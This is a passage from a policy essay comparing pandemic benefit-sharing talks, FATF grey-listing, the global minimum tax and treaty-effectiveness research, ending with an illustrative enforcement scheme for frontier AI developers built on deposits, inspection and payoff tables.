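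The argument for open access is mainly about speed. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. A week of legal negotiation would have turned those two days into nine. But a standard contract that companies sign before an outbreak would avoid that delay. GISAID, a database for flu and coronavirus sequences, already requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms, and scientists shared millions of coronavirus sequences through it during the pandemic.

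In July 2026, African countries and the European Union each proposed a compromise. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that both plans include binding contracts and recognised databases. The plans differ on where samples and data should be kept, on what terms others may use them, and when a user's obligations begin. More than 80 countries had already submitted draft contracts in December 2025. Negotiators still have to decide whether the annex will include complete contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave the WHO to bargain with each manufacturer. Complete contracts would give manufacturers less room to demand easier terms.

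The annex may not cover influenza viruses. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a note in the draft mentions excluding them. That would leave them under the 2011 framework, including its gap for genetic sequences.

Governments missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. Their ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds between January and March 2027. Countries cannot ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they settle the annex, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine companies, has left the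 WHO.

### Does control over access explain who pays?

| Scheme | What companies receive | Whether anyone can withhold it | When they owe something | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu framework | Virus samples | Yes, but companies can use published sequences instead | Every year, and in a pandemic | Over $250 million, and contracts for roughly 400 million doses |
| Seed treaty | Seed samples | Partly, because companies have other sources | After selling a product that others may not breed from | A few hundred thousand dollars by the end of the 2010s |
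| Cali Fund | Genetic sequences | No | Every year, but payment is voluntary | $10,588 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Samples and sequences of other pathogens | Still in dispute | Mainly in a pandemic | Not in force |

The simplest explanation is that companies pay for what they need when someone can withhold it, but not when they can copy it freely. The flu framework and the Cali Fund fit this well. If it is right, AI models with published weights would pose the same problem, because companies could copy them freely.

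Control over access can get a company to accept a contract, but the contract must also contain a duty that is hard to avoid. Under the seed treaty, gene banks could refuse to supply anyone who did not sign. Companies signed, but they paid very little because the contract let them avoid the event that triggered payment. The duty to share vaccine doses in the flu contracts is harder to avoid, because a manufacturer cannot sell vaccine in a pandemic without producing the doses it promised to share.

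The flu framework's annual contributions are weaker evidence than its dose contracts that controlling access makes companies share benefits. The obligation to contribute appears to come from the framework itself rather than from the contract for samples, so companies may pay partly to stay on good terms with the WHO. The contributions are also small. They total $28 million a year, which is 0.4 per cent of flu vaccine sales if those are around $7 billion, and only a few dozen companies have to divide that amount. The Cali Fund is trying to raise more than thirty times as much from thousands of companies and has existed for less than two years, so some of the difference in results might remain even if it could deny companies access to the databases.

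Laws can make people pay for things they could copy freely. Since 1965, Germany has charged a levy on recording equipment to compensate musicians and authors for private copying. The seller of the equipment pays the levy, so no one has to trace who copied which song. A government could similarly charge drug or seed companies on their domestic sales and send the money to the Cali Fund, while leaving the databases open. If several countries did this and the money arrived, that would suggest the fund is failing now more because payment is voluntary than because the data is open.

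## Money-laundering rules and the global minimum tax

A company loses nothing by ignoring the Cali Fund, but two schemes in international finance put more pressure on countries that stay out. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes a list of countries with weak rules against money laundering, and foreign banks may then treat customers there as riskier. Under the global minimum tax, part of a deal that more than 130 countries reached in 2021, other governments can collect the tax that a low-tax country leaves uncollected.

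### From recommendations to a grey list

Money launderers make the proceeds of crime look legitimate. A country that tolerates them can attract deposits while the crime mostly hurts people elsewhere, so each government has some reason to leave strict rules to others.

The G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with 16 members. Its 40 recommendations to governments include criminalising money laundering and making banks check who their customers are. According to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), FATF has 39 members and a staff of 65, and its rules are not binding under international law. Nine regional bodies have extended the rules to more than 200 economies, most of which had no part in writing them.

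The recommendations gain force in four steps.

1. Experts from other governments and international bodies evaluate each country about once a decade. They grade its laws and judge how well those laws work in practice.
2. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it does too little, FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees a plan with deadlines.
3. Foreign banks look harder at payments to and from the country. They may delay them, charge more or stop doing business there.
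4. Local banks and businesses press their government to pass the missing laws, so that FATF will take the country off the list.

FATF does not order banks to take the third step. Grey-listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer connected to the country (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026). But banks' own regulators can fine them for missing a launderer. Such fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, according to a talk by the political scientist Julia Morse at the UCLA Burkle Center. Suppose a bank earns $2 million a year from a small country and estimates a 1 per cent chance each year of a $500 million fine for something a customer there does. The expected fine is $5 million a year, so the bank does better to leave.

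Like the nuclear industry's insurer, the banks are protecting their own money, so the threat is credible. Leaving the punishment to the banks also lets governments put pressure on allies without openly punishing them. Zerden cites Morse's count of at least eighteen official American allies that have appeared on the list.

FATF also has a blacklist for the most serious cases. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial dealings with them, and to check dealings with Myanmar more strictly. The grey list had 22 names in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). FATF added two countries and removed two in June, then removed four in October, leaving 18.

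### Listed countries change their laws

Fewer than ten countries had a law against financing terrorism in 2001. About 20 had a strong one in 2009, and more than 100 did in 2015. FATF introduced the current version of its list in 2010, near the start of that rise.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) concludes that listing significantly increased the number of countries with such laws. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that almost all listed countries had adopted a strong version after 60 months, compared with about 25 per cent of unlisted countries, and that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one.

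"Eight times" is consistent with the roughly fourfold gap between 25 and nearly 100 per cent if it refers to the chance of acting in any given month. A country with a 0.48 per cent chance each month has about a 25 per cent chance of acting within 60 months. With eight times that monthly chance, it has a 90 per cent chance of acting in the same period.

FATF did not choose countries at random. In 2009, none of the countries it later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 per cent of those it never listed, so the listed countries had more catching up to do. They also had to fix the faults FATF named before they could leave the list, so some of the difference comes from the exit rule itself. But these factors cannot easily explain the whole reversal, because the listed countries overtook the others. Morse notes that unlisted countries such as Germany and Brazil were slower to pass comprehensive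 laws than some listed countries.

### How much the banks react

Morse argues that governments respond to listing because banks move money away. She originally estimated that listing reduced foreign banks' business with a country by about 14 per cent. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) questions that mechanism. Missing data had cut her sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When all 47 are included, the estimated fall is only 2 or 3 per cent and could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that banks consult many official lists and buy detailed profiles of individual customers, so they learn little from a FATF listing.

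Other evidence suggests that listing does hurt countries financially. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, estimates that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $40 billion a year, that is $130 million to $260 million a quarter. When the study compares countries just on either side of the cut-off for listing, which should be fairly similar, it finds a fall of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After FATF removes a country from the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost money returns.

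The size of the penalty is still uncertain because the studies measure different flows over different periods. Governments plainly fear it, and that may be enough to make them pass laws. But a threat that works mainly through fear is less reliable, because governments could learn that being listed does them little harm. Brookings, which wants similar enforcement for AI standards, treats exclusion from financial markets as the known result of defying FATF, but the evidence does not support that much confidence.

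### Compliance on paper

A country can pass a law to leave the list and then barely enforce it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 per cent of countries comply or largely comply with the recommendation to criminalise money laundering. Yet in field experiments, banks often failed to screen suspicious customers as the law required, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. Leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that it had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities.

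FATF now grades effectiveness as well as laws. It rated 84 per cent of the outcomes it assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

Nobody has shown convincingly that the list reduces crime. Money laundering is hard to measure because launderers hide it. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse says they become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law on terrorist financing. She accepts that a government worried enough to pass the law may also be fighting terrorism in other ways. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) describes a preliminary analysis in which terrorism was still increasing three years after a country's listing. That does not prove that listing failed, because the list has included countries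 at war, such as Yemen and Syria, where terrorism might have increased even more if they had not been listed.

### What the list costs poor countries

In June 2025, FATF's lists included twelve countries in Africa and only three in what Insight Threat Intelligence calls the Global North. A poor country with little financial crime must still pay for the laws, the regulators and a unit to process banks' reports of suspicious payments. Morse cites Fiji as a country that might reasonably have other priorities.

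Banks can also do more harm than FATF intends. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now depend on a single regional one, which can charge more. For a time, no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. The list is only part of the cause, because stricter capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis also made such places less profitable for banks. *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion* finds that the most notable harm comes from countries rushing to complete the plan and leave the list. This raises banks' compliance costs, so they drop customers who are expensive to check.

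FATF has tried to soften these effects. It changed its listing rules in 2024 after criticism that poorer countries stayed listed longest, according to Vixio's *FATF Overhauls Greylist Rules To Help Poorer Nations*. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that in October 2026 it agreed to tailor its evaluations to countries with little administrative capacity. But private companies do the enforcement, at no cost to FATF, so FATF has little control over how harsh it is and cannot make a bank return to a country the bank has left.

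### Collecting another country's missing tax

Low-tax countries gain by undercutting their neighbours to attract multinational groups' profits, but if all countries cut their rates, they end up with less revenue and no advantage. The global minimum tax sets a minimum rate of 15 per cent for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

Suppose a French group has a subsidiary that earns €100 million in a country with a 5 per cent tax rate. The subsidiary pays €5 million there, which is €10 million below the floor. (The rules exempt a small return on local wages and equipment, so the real shortfall would be somewhat smaller.) RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* sets out the order in which governments may claim the missing €10 million.

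- The low-tax country can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax.
- If it doesn't, France can collect it from the parent company.
- If France has not adopted the rules, other countries where the group operates can collect it from the group's companies there. This backstop is the undertaxed profits rule.

The table shows what each government collects, in millions of euros. It accounts for the exemption that American groups received in January 2026 and leaves out America's own taxes.

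| Where the group is based | What the low-tax country does | Low-tax country collects | Other countries collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Keeps its 5 per cent rate | 5 | 10 |
| France | Adds a top-up tax | 15 | 0 |
| United States, since 2026 | Keeps its 5 per cent rate | 5 | 0 |
| United States, since 2026 | Adds a top-up tax | 15 | 0 |

The French group pays €15 million whether or not the low-tax country joins. If the country refuses, €10 million of that goes to France. Ireland, Singapore and Bermuda, which all used low taxes to attract multinationals, now apply a 15 per cent rate to large groups.

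The minimum tax is a non-party measure that raises revenue for the countries enforcing it, so their threat to use it is easy to believe. In a trade ban or Nordhaus's climate club, by contrast, members have to risk some of their own trade to punish an outsider.

The global minimum tax also needs no participation threshold, because each country adopts it through its own laws. By 2025 more than 50 countries had passed it or begun to, including most of the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. China and India had not. In January 2024 the OECD, which had organised the negotiations, estimated that the tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year. The estimate predates the American exemption, so the real figure is probably lower.

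### The treaty that needed America

The other part of the 2021 deal would have changed where the largest groups pay tax. Existing rules mostly let a country tax a foreign company only if it has offices or staff there, but a technology company can earn billions from a country's users without either. Several governments had responded by taxing digital services, and the treaty to implement this change would have removed those taxes, according to the OECD's *Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges* (2023).

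The treaty's formula, known as Amount A, covers groups with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10 per cent of revenue. The countries where their customers are would gain the right to tax 25 per cent of the profit above that margin, as BDO's *OECD Releases Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* explains.

Alphabet, for example, had revenue of about $400 billion and profit of about $150 billion in 2025. Its first $40 billion of profit, equal to 10 per cent of its revenue, would stay under the old rules. A quarter of the remaining $110 billion, or $27.5 billion, would be reallocated. A country with 4 per cent of Alphabet's sales could tax $1.1 billion of that and, at a 25 per cent rate, collect $275 million. Across all companies, the treaty would have reallocated about $200 billion of profits a year, according to Fibre2Fashion's *OECD releases multilateral convention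 to tackle global tax issues* (2023). Unlike a national fund for AI wealth, the treaty would have sent money to other countries where AI companies have customers.

The treaty could not take effect without the United States. Its drafters divided 1,000 points among countries according to how many of the covered groups have their headquarters in each, and the countries that ratify it need at least 600 points between them. The United States has 486, according to OECD Pillars' *OECD Releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention*, which leaves 514 for all other countries combined.

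Under a rule like this, a single country can block a treaty if its share is larger than the share that may stay out. Here up to 400 points may stay out, so 486 is enough for a veto. The American share of emissions under the Kyoto Protocol was too small for a veto.

The American constitution makes the veto easier to use. Two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so if all 100 had voted, 34 could have kept this one from taking effect anywhere in the world.

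A lower threshold would not have solved the problem. If the

treaty had required 500 points, the other countries could have met the threshold without the United States with 14 points to spare, but any of them with more than 14 points would then have had a veto. The treaty would also have covered little more than half of the corporate groups it was meant for, and other countries' existing tax treaties with the United States would still have protected American companies. The United States had a veto under the points system mostly because so many of the companies were American.

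Digital Policy Alert's *US participation in OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A* (2025) reports that President Trump ended American participation in the treaty on the first day of his second term. The treaty has not taken effect. At the end of October 2026, participating countries asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

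### How American groups got their exemption

Other countries could adopt the minimum tax without American approval. The undertaxed profits rule let them tax an American group's foreign subsidiary on low-taxed profits that the group earned in the United States. The OECD saw the rule as an essential reason for countries to join, but the Trump administration saw it as foreign governments taxing American profits.

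In May 2025 Congress drafted section 899, a retaliatory measure that would have imposed extra American taxes on certain payments to people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", including the undertaxed profits rule. The G7 agreed in June to exempt American groups, and Congress then dropped section 899 at the Trump administration's request. Many other countries objected that the concession would put them at a disadvantage, according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* (2026).

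On 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the OECD's tax forum agreed on a "side-by-side" system for the global minimum tax (Göbel and Behrens, 2026, *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*). An American group can now avoid both the tax on the parent company and the undertaxed profits rule, but it still has to pay any domestic top-up tax in the countries where it earns its profits. According to EY (2026), the exemption covers financial years from January 2026, and countries with minimum tax laws have committed to implementing it.

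The official reason is that the United States already has adequate minimum taxes. These are looser in at least one important way, because a company can average its foreign taxes across countries. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a country that charges 5 per cent and another €100 million in one that charges 25 per cent. Its average is 15 per cent, so it may owe the United States nothing more. Under the international rules, which apply the 15 per cent minimum to each country separately, it would owe another €10 million on the low-taxed profits.

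The exemption gives other groups a reason to move their headquarters to the United States, as Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* (2026) points out. It also weakens the pressure on low-tax countries. In the table, a country that drops its top-up tax for American groups gives up €10 million, but no other country collects that money under the minimum tax. The country could use the lower tax to attract American investment, as it did before 2021.

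### Pressure on the strongest state

Sarson (2026), in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, argues that the tax has survived because its main supporters stayed and the new rules leave little room for other large economies to demand the exemption given to the United States. At the beginning of January 2026, only the United States qualified for it. He also thinks the new rules have reduced the danger that low-tax countries will cut their top-up taxes for American companies, though it is too early to know whether they will.

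The sequence of events suggests that the threat of retaliation, which Nordhaus had left out of his model of a climate club, won the exemption. Canada gave way in a similar dispute in June 2025, when it dropped its digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks. The 2021 deal offers another explanation for part of the minimum tax concession. Countries had already promised to consider how the American system could coexist with the international one, so some accommodation was likely under any president, though it would probably have been narrower without section 899. A later American government could choose closer alignment, which the economist Kimberly Clausing recommends in *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (Clausing, 2026).

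FATF has not really tested its list against the United States. Morse notes that American laws on trusts and property still let people hide money there, yet FATF has never listed the country. A bank loses almost nothing if it stops serving Nauru, but a large international bank can hardly avoid the American financial system. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report who owns them, which conflicts with one of FATF's main aims. FATF adopted its latest evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December.

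Other countries failed to penalise the United States for staying outside the minimum tax, but they can still tax American multinationals on profits earned within their borders. Europe or Japan could similarly require any AI model sold there, including American models, to pass a safety test. They would find it much harder to punish the United States for what its developers do at home, such as training or using a dangerous model without releasing it.

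## What the cases have in common and how an AI commitment could be built

Each scheme in the table asked companies or governments to bear a cost that mostly benefited others.

| Promise, and who made it | What started the duty | Who checked | What a breach cost | What joining brought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul pledges, AI companies | Signing, with one deadline | Outside researchers | Bad publicity | Goodwill | Most Seoul signatories published frameworks; several developers later weakened pause pledges |
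| White House accord, six AI companies | Signing, then dates from 31 December 2026 | Auditors the companies hire | Perhaps a consumer-protection case | Goodwill | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Returns above 100 times the investment | OpenAI's non-profit | A negotiated exchange for shares | Capital for OpenAI | Ended before it paid out |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states | 43 ratifications | International inspectors | Lost supplies, possible UN sanctions | Civilian technology | Most members never built a bomb |
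| Montreal Protocol, all states | Ratifications covering two thirds of consumption | National reports, air samples | Possible loss of trade | Trade, and money for poorer members | 99.5 per cent phase-out |
| Paris Agreement, nearly all states | 55 countries with 55 per cent of emissions | Expert reviewers | Nothing | Goodwill, some finance | Pledges fall far short of the goal |
| Responsible Care, chemical companies | Joining the trade association | Members, later auditors | Expulsion, never used | Reputation | No faster fall in pollution |
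| INPO, nuclear operators | Running a reactor | Teams of about 20 | Higher premiums, angry peers | Cheaper insurance | Safer plants, cause uncertain |
| Bangladesh Accord, clothing brands | Signing | Independent inspectors | Arbitration | Shared inspections | Over 80 per cent of first-round hazards fixed |
| Flu framework, vaccine makers | Receiving samples, or a pandemic | World Health Organization | A contract claim | Virus samples | Over $250 million; doses untested |
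| Cali Fund, users of genetic data | Size of company | Nobody | Nothing | A certificate | $10,588 |
| FATF rules, governments | Joining FATF or a regional body | Other governments' experts | Grey-listing | Easier banking | Many new laws, weak enforcement |
| Global minimum tax, governments | Each country's own law | Tax authorities | Other countries take the revenue | Keeping the revenue | Over 50 countries, but American groups largely exempt |

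The promises that changed expensive behaviour usually had an enforcer with its own reason to act. The nuclear insurer, the banks and the tax authorities all protect or earn money when they penalise someone. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions hurt outsiders more than members once most large markets had joined. Countries that do not comply with the treaty's extension to HFCs can still lose market access, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*.

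There are exceptions in both directions. Most Seoul signatories published safety frameworks without facing a penalty if they didn't, but publishing took little effort. The American garment alliance reported repairs as good as the Accord's without giving unions a right to sue, but its factories could still lose their buyers. A strong enforcer was not enough against the United States, which could retaliate against countries that taxed its companies.

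Inspection without consequences has a poor record. Certification did little to improve Responsible Care, and governments that fall behind on their Paris pledges are mostly just asked questions. *Beyond Pledge and Review* found the same in other international agreements, where reviews alone gave states little incentive to make major policy changes.

Participation thresholds matter less than one might conclude from the six-developer game. The Bangladesh Accord and the minimum tax had none, and Kyoto's threshold helped Russia extract concessions.

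### What 224 studies of treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) offers a broader check on these patterns by gathering 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. It combines the results of the 82 better studies on a common statistical scale. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the project took ten years and began with 24,096 records from 11 databases.

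The review covered treaties in six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. In the other fields, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to help. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement, and reports that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Most AI pledges so far rely on transparency.

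Trade treaties may work better because each side makes concessions in return for the other's. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts them with human rights treaties, under which a government gains little from another's compliance, and with disarmament treaties, under which one cheat can endanger everyone and independent inspection becomes essential. AI safety looks most like disarmament. Making market access depend on meeting safety standards would add some of the reciprocity of trade treaties.

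The review also found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen to them for breaking the terms. Polluting chemical companies had a similar reason to join Responsible Care.

Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from ratification or entry into force, which fits the enforcement explanation less well. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing change governments' behaviour through social pressure. Governments may also sign when they are already about to change, in which case the treaty gets credit for decisions they had made anyway.

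### Easy promises and missing failures

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) share Barrett's doubts about high compliance and compare treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If the cut is 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty. Downs and colleagues put the Montreal Protocol among the easy cases.

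Some scholars blame most breaches on vague treaties, weak administration or events outside a government's control, and prefer helping governments comply to punishing them. Some of the cases support this view. Badly managed garment factories did not improve under pressure, and developing countries needed money to replace CFCs. Penalizing a party that tried to comply and failed is probably useless unless it also gets the means to comply.

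The comparison also leaves out proposals that collapsed in negotiation, because researchers mostly study schemes that started and lasted long enough to produce data. The 2012 garment agreement, for example, never got enough signatures, so there are no repair statistics for it. Favourable conditions tend to occur together, as they did for INPO, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

### An illustrative scheme

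This hypothetical scheme combines rules suggested by the cases. Developers would sign a contract with an independent non-profit, and governments and large customers would buy only from developers that hold its certificate.

| Part | Rule | Lesson behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Developers test models trained with more than 10^25 operations at set stages, and fix dangerous faults before using or releasing them | Responsible Care's auditors certified procedures, not results |
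| Revision | A technical panel updates the limit and the tests every six months, unless members from two countries with most of the members' computing power object | Companies rewrote their own frameworks |
| Threshold | The main duties start once developers with two thirds of frontier computing power have signed | Montreal counted consumption as well as countries |
| Before the threshold | Each signatory pays a deposit, registers its large chip clusters and reports serious incidents | Developers dropped promises that had not yet cost them anything |
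| After the threshold | Testing, repairs and contributions begin | Nobody pays for a scheme too small to work |
| Inspection | Permanent inspectors see training records, visit data centres and hear from employees in confidence | INPO employs people who know as much as those they inspect |
| Penalties | A member loses 1 per cent of its deposit for a late report, 10 per cent for a fault left unrepaired and all of it for hiding a breach | A small breach needs a penalty that someone will really impose |
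| Exit | A member gives a year's notice and gets its deposit back a year after leaving, once any cases are over | Canada left Kyoto days before the first period ended |
| Contribution | Each member pays 0.5 per cent of its AI revenue every year | Seed companies avoided a duty that depended on how they sold a product |
| Distribution | Recipient countries share 30 per cent equally and 70 per cent by population, counting people in the poorest countries twice | Nearly half the Cali Fund's money could have gone to wealthy countries if it followed recorded origin |

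The computing limit would be hard to agree on. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that only four set limits. Their thresholds for a complete ban run from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. Their thresholds for licensing or monitoring, which this scheme requires, run from 10^22 to 10^25.

It matters who may change the limit later. Business Standard reports that the White House accord leaves standards to regular meetings of the signatories. Scholefield and colleagues would give the job to national AI safety institutes, which could also order a pause during training. One earlier proposal they review would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year. The six-monthly panel is faster than the Geneva plan and less dependent on the companies than the accord, but its members would still need protection from both governments and companies.

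Inspection rules need more detail than a short contract can hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, leaves such details for parties to settle separately, as countries do with the IAEA. The basic right of entry should be in the contract itself, since a developer could otherwise sign and then negotiate over access for years.

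### Six developers in three countries

Suppose three developers are based in country A, two in B and one in C. Their shares of the world's frontier computing power add up to 100 points. Meeting the standard costs a developer $60 million a year for each point it holds, and the contribution adds $5 million. The lower accident risk is worth $100 million a point to each developer if all six comply, but $87 million a point if those that comply hold only 87 points in total.

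Members therefore gain overall only when the scheme covers more than 65 points, which is why the threshold is two thirds. Developers with up to a third of computing power can stay out without blocking the scheme. No single developer can block it, because the largest has 25 points. Country B, with 33, falls just short of a veto. Country A has 57 points, so its government could block the scheme by forbidding its developers to sign. Removing that veto would require a threshold of 43 points or less, and members of a scheme covering only 43 points would have a net loss of $22 million per point.

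Developers without a certificate lose sales worth $70 million a point. B2, the holdout, loses only $20 million because it sells mainly to customers at home who do not ask for a certificate. The table gives each developer's yearly gain in millions of dollars, compared with having no scheme.

| Developer | Share | All six comply | B2 stays out | B2 stays out and A2 cheats unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
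| A1 | 25 | 875 | 550 | 50 |
| A2 | 20 | 700 | 440 | 1,240 |
| A3 | 12 | 420 | 264 | 24 |
| B1 | 20 | 700 | 440 | 40 |
| B2 | 13 | 455 | 871 | 611 |
| C1 | 10 | 350 | 220 | 20 |

The scheme still works without B2, which makes $871 million by staying out and would make $455 million by joining. The other five still gain, and each would do worse by leaving.

The cheater is a bigger problem. A2 saves $1.2 billion by skipping the tests and loses $400 million because the industry is less safe, so it gains $800 million, while the honest members are left with almost nothing. If each member has deposited $100 million a point, A2 has $2 billion at stake and loses on average by cheating if inspectors have more than a 40 per cent chance of catching it. Every member gains on average by cheating if that chance is 30 per cent, and none does if it is 60 per cent.

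The contributions come to $435 million a year without B2. Suppose administration takes $35 million and three countries share the other $400 million. The first, with 100 million people, receives $180 million. The second, which has 40 million people and is among the poorest, receives $152 million. The third, with 20 million people, receives $68 million. That is between $1.80 and $3.80 a person, which might pay for a training programme or some computing power but would not make up for many lost jobs.

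### Where the scheme breaks

The members may not want to punish A2 after catching it. Expelling A2 would leave the scheme covering 67 points and the other members gaining $2 million a point. If they forgave A2 and it went back to complying, they would gain $22 million a point. This is Barrett's renegotiation problem, and A2 can anticipate it. An independent panel should therefore decide whether A2 loses its deposit, without asking the members. The panel cannot solve the problem if A1 cheats, because expelling A1 would reduce coverage to 62 points and end everyone's duties.

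The deposit also fails to deter cheating if the prize is large enough. If A2 thinks that skipping the tests gives it an extra 10 per cent chance of a lead worth $50 billion, it expects to gain $5 billion by skipping them. Losing $2 billion would not deter it, even if inspectors were certain to find out afterwards. They would have to stop the model before A2 could use it.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might trade AI benefits for safety commitments, recommends deposits, agreed penalties and small reversible steps, but warns that all of these may fail late in the AI race. A country whose AI gave it enormous wealth or new weapons could break almost any promise and lose little by it. Other countries might refuse to make a deal with it just because they expected this to happen.

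### A small strict club or a broad weak one

In the numerical example, the members could bring in B2 by weakening the standard to less than a third of its full strength. At a quarter strength, all six would join and each would gain $5 million a point. The five members gain $22 million a point with the full standard and B2 outside, so they are better off keeping the standard strict.

Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties have less effect when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because each compromise weakens the text. But countries that already trust one another may choose to negotiate in smaller groups, so the number of countries may not be the cause.

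The case for a broad club is strongest if one careless developer can cause a disaster alone. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* makes this argument about companies that make DNA to order. Even if most of them screen orders for dangerous sequences, a criminal can go to one that does not. In the AI example, safety rises steadily with each point of coverage. But if B2 could release a model that helped anyone build a weapon, 87 points of coverage might be worth much less than $87 million a point, and below $65 million the members would lose money.

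The choice therefore depends on the type of danger. A strict club suits accidents when each developer's share of the risk is mostly proportional to its activity. For dangerous model weights that anyone can copy, a modest rule that everyone follows could do more good. A club could use both approaches by asking outsiders to accept only the rule on weights.

### One deal for safety and benefits, or two

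Linking safety standards to benefit sharing gives countries without frontier developers a reason to accept duties such as refusing to host companies that avoid the standards. The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent, since China and India joined only after other countries promised money. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives for an AI treaty.

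But the money in the illustrative scheme goes to the wrong parties to change what developers do, and B2 gets none of it. The contribution also raises the coverage at which members break even from 60 points to 65, and gives every developer more reason to stay out. If the safety duties lapse, recipient countries lose this income through no fault of their own.

A joint deal can also take longer to negotiate. The unfinished annex on benefit sharing is delaying the whole Pandemic Agreement. An AI safety agreement might similarly wait years while governments argue over who should receive $435 million.

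A rival country may want influence rather than money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power sharing, which changes it. The essay argues that ordinary benefits are unlikely to persuade China to give up its most advanced AI development, because China could be left with little if the United States later broke its word. A vote on how the United States used its best models would be worth more to China but much harder for an American president to offer.

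The country that is behind may even have to make concessions to the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a country far ahead has less reason to join an agreement, but that the one behind can offer it better terms. Suppose winning the race is worth 3 to the leader, an equal agreement is worth 1, and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The leader prefers the agreement only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 58 per cent. If concessions make the agreement worth 1.5 to the leader, that threshold falls to 37.5 per cent.

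A separate safety contract and benefit-sharing fund, with a limited link between them, look better than one package. The safety contract could start as soon as it met its threshold, while governments negotiated the fund. A recipient that sheltered a developer avoiding the safety standard would lose its share of the fund. If the safety contract lapsed, payments would continue for two years so that clinics and schools could adjust. But developers might accept the safety contract and then stall on the fund, as companies have with the Cali Fund. Governments could reduce that risk by collecting the contribution as a levy.

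### Companies first or governments first

Companies can move sooner than governments. Clothing brands signed the Bangladesh Accord within weeks of the factory collapse, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to come into force. AI developers could begin with shared tests, incident reports and deposits, which carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to delay models.

However, companies alone could not have brought in B2. If the government of country B told its agencies and banks to buy only certified AI, staying out would cost B2 $70 million per point, so it would join. Governments can also give inspectors legal powers, exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law and bind companies that refuse to sign. Only governments can make promises about their own military projects.

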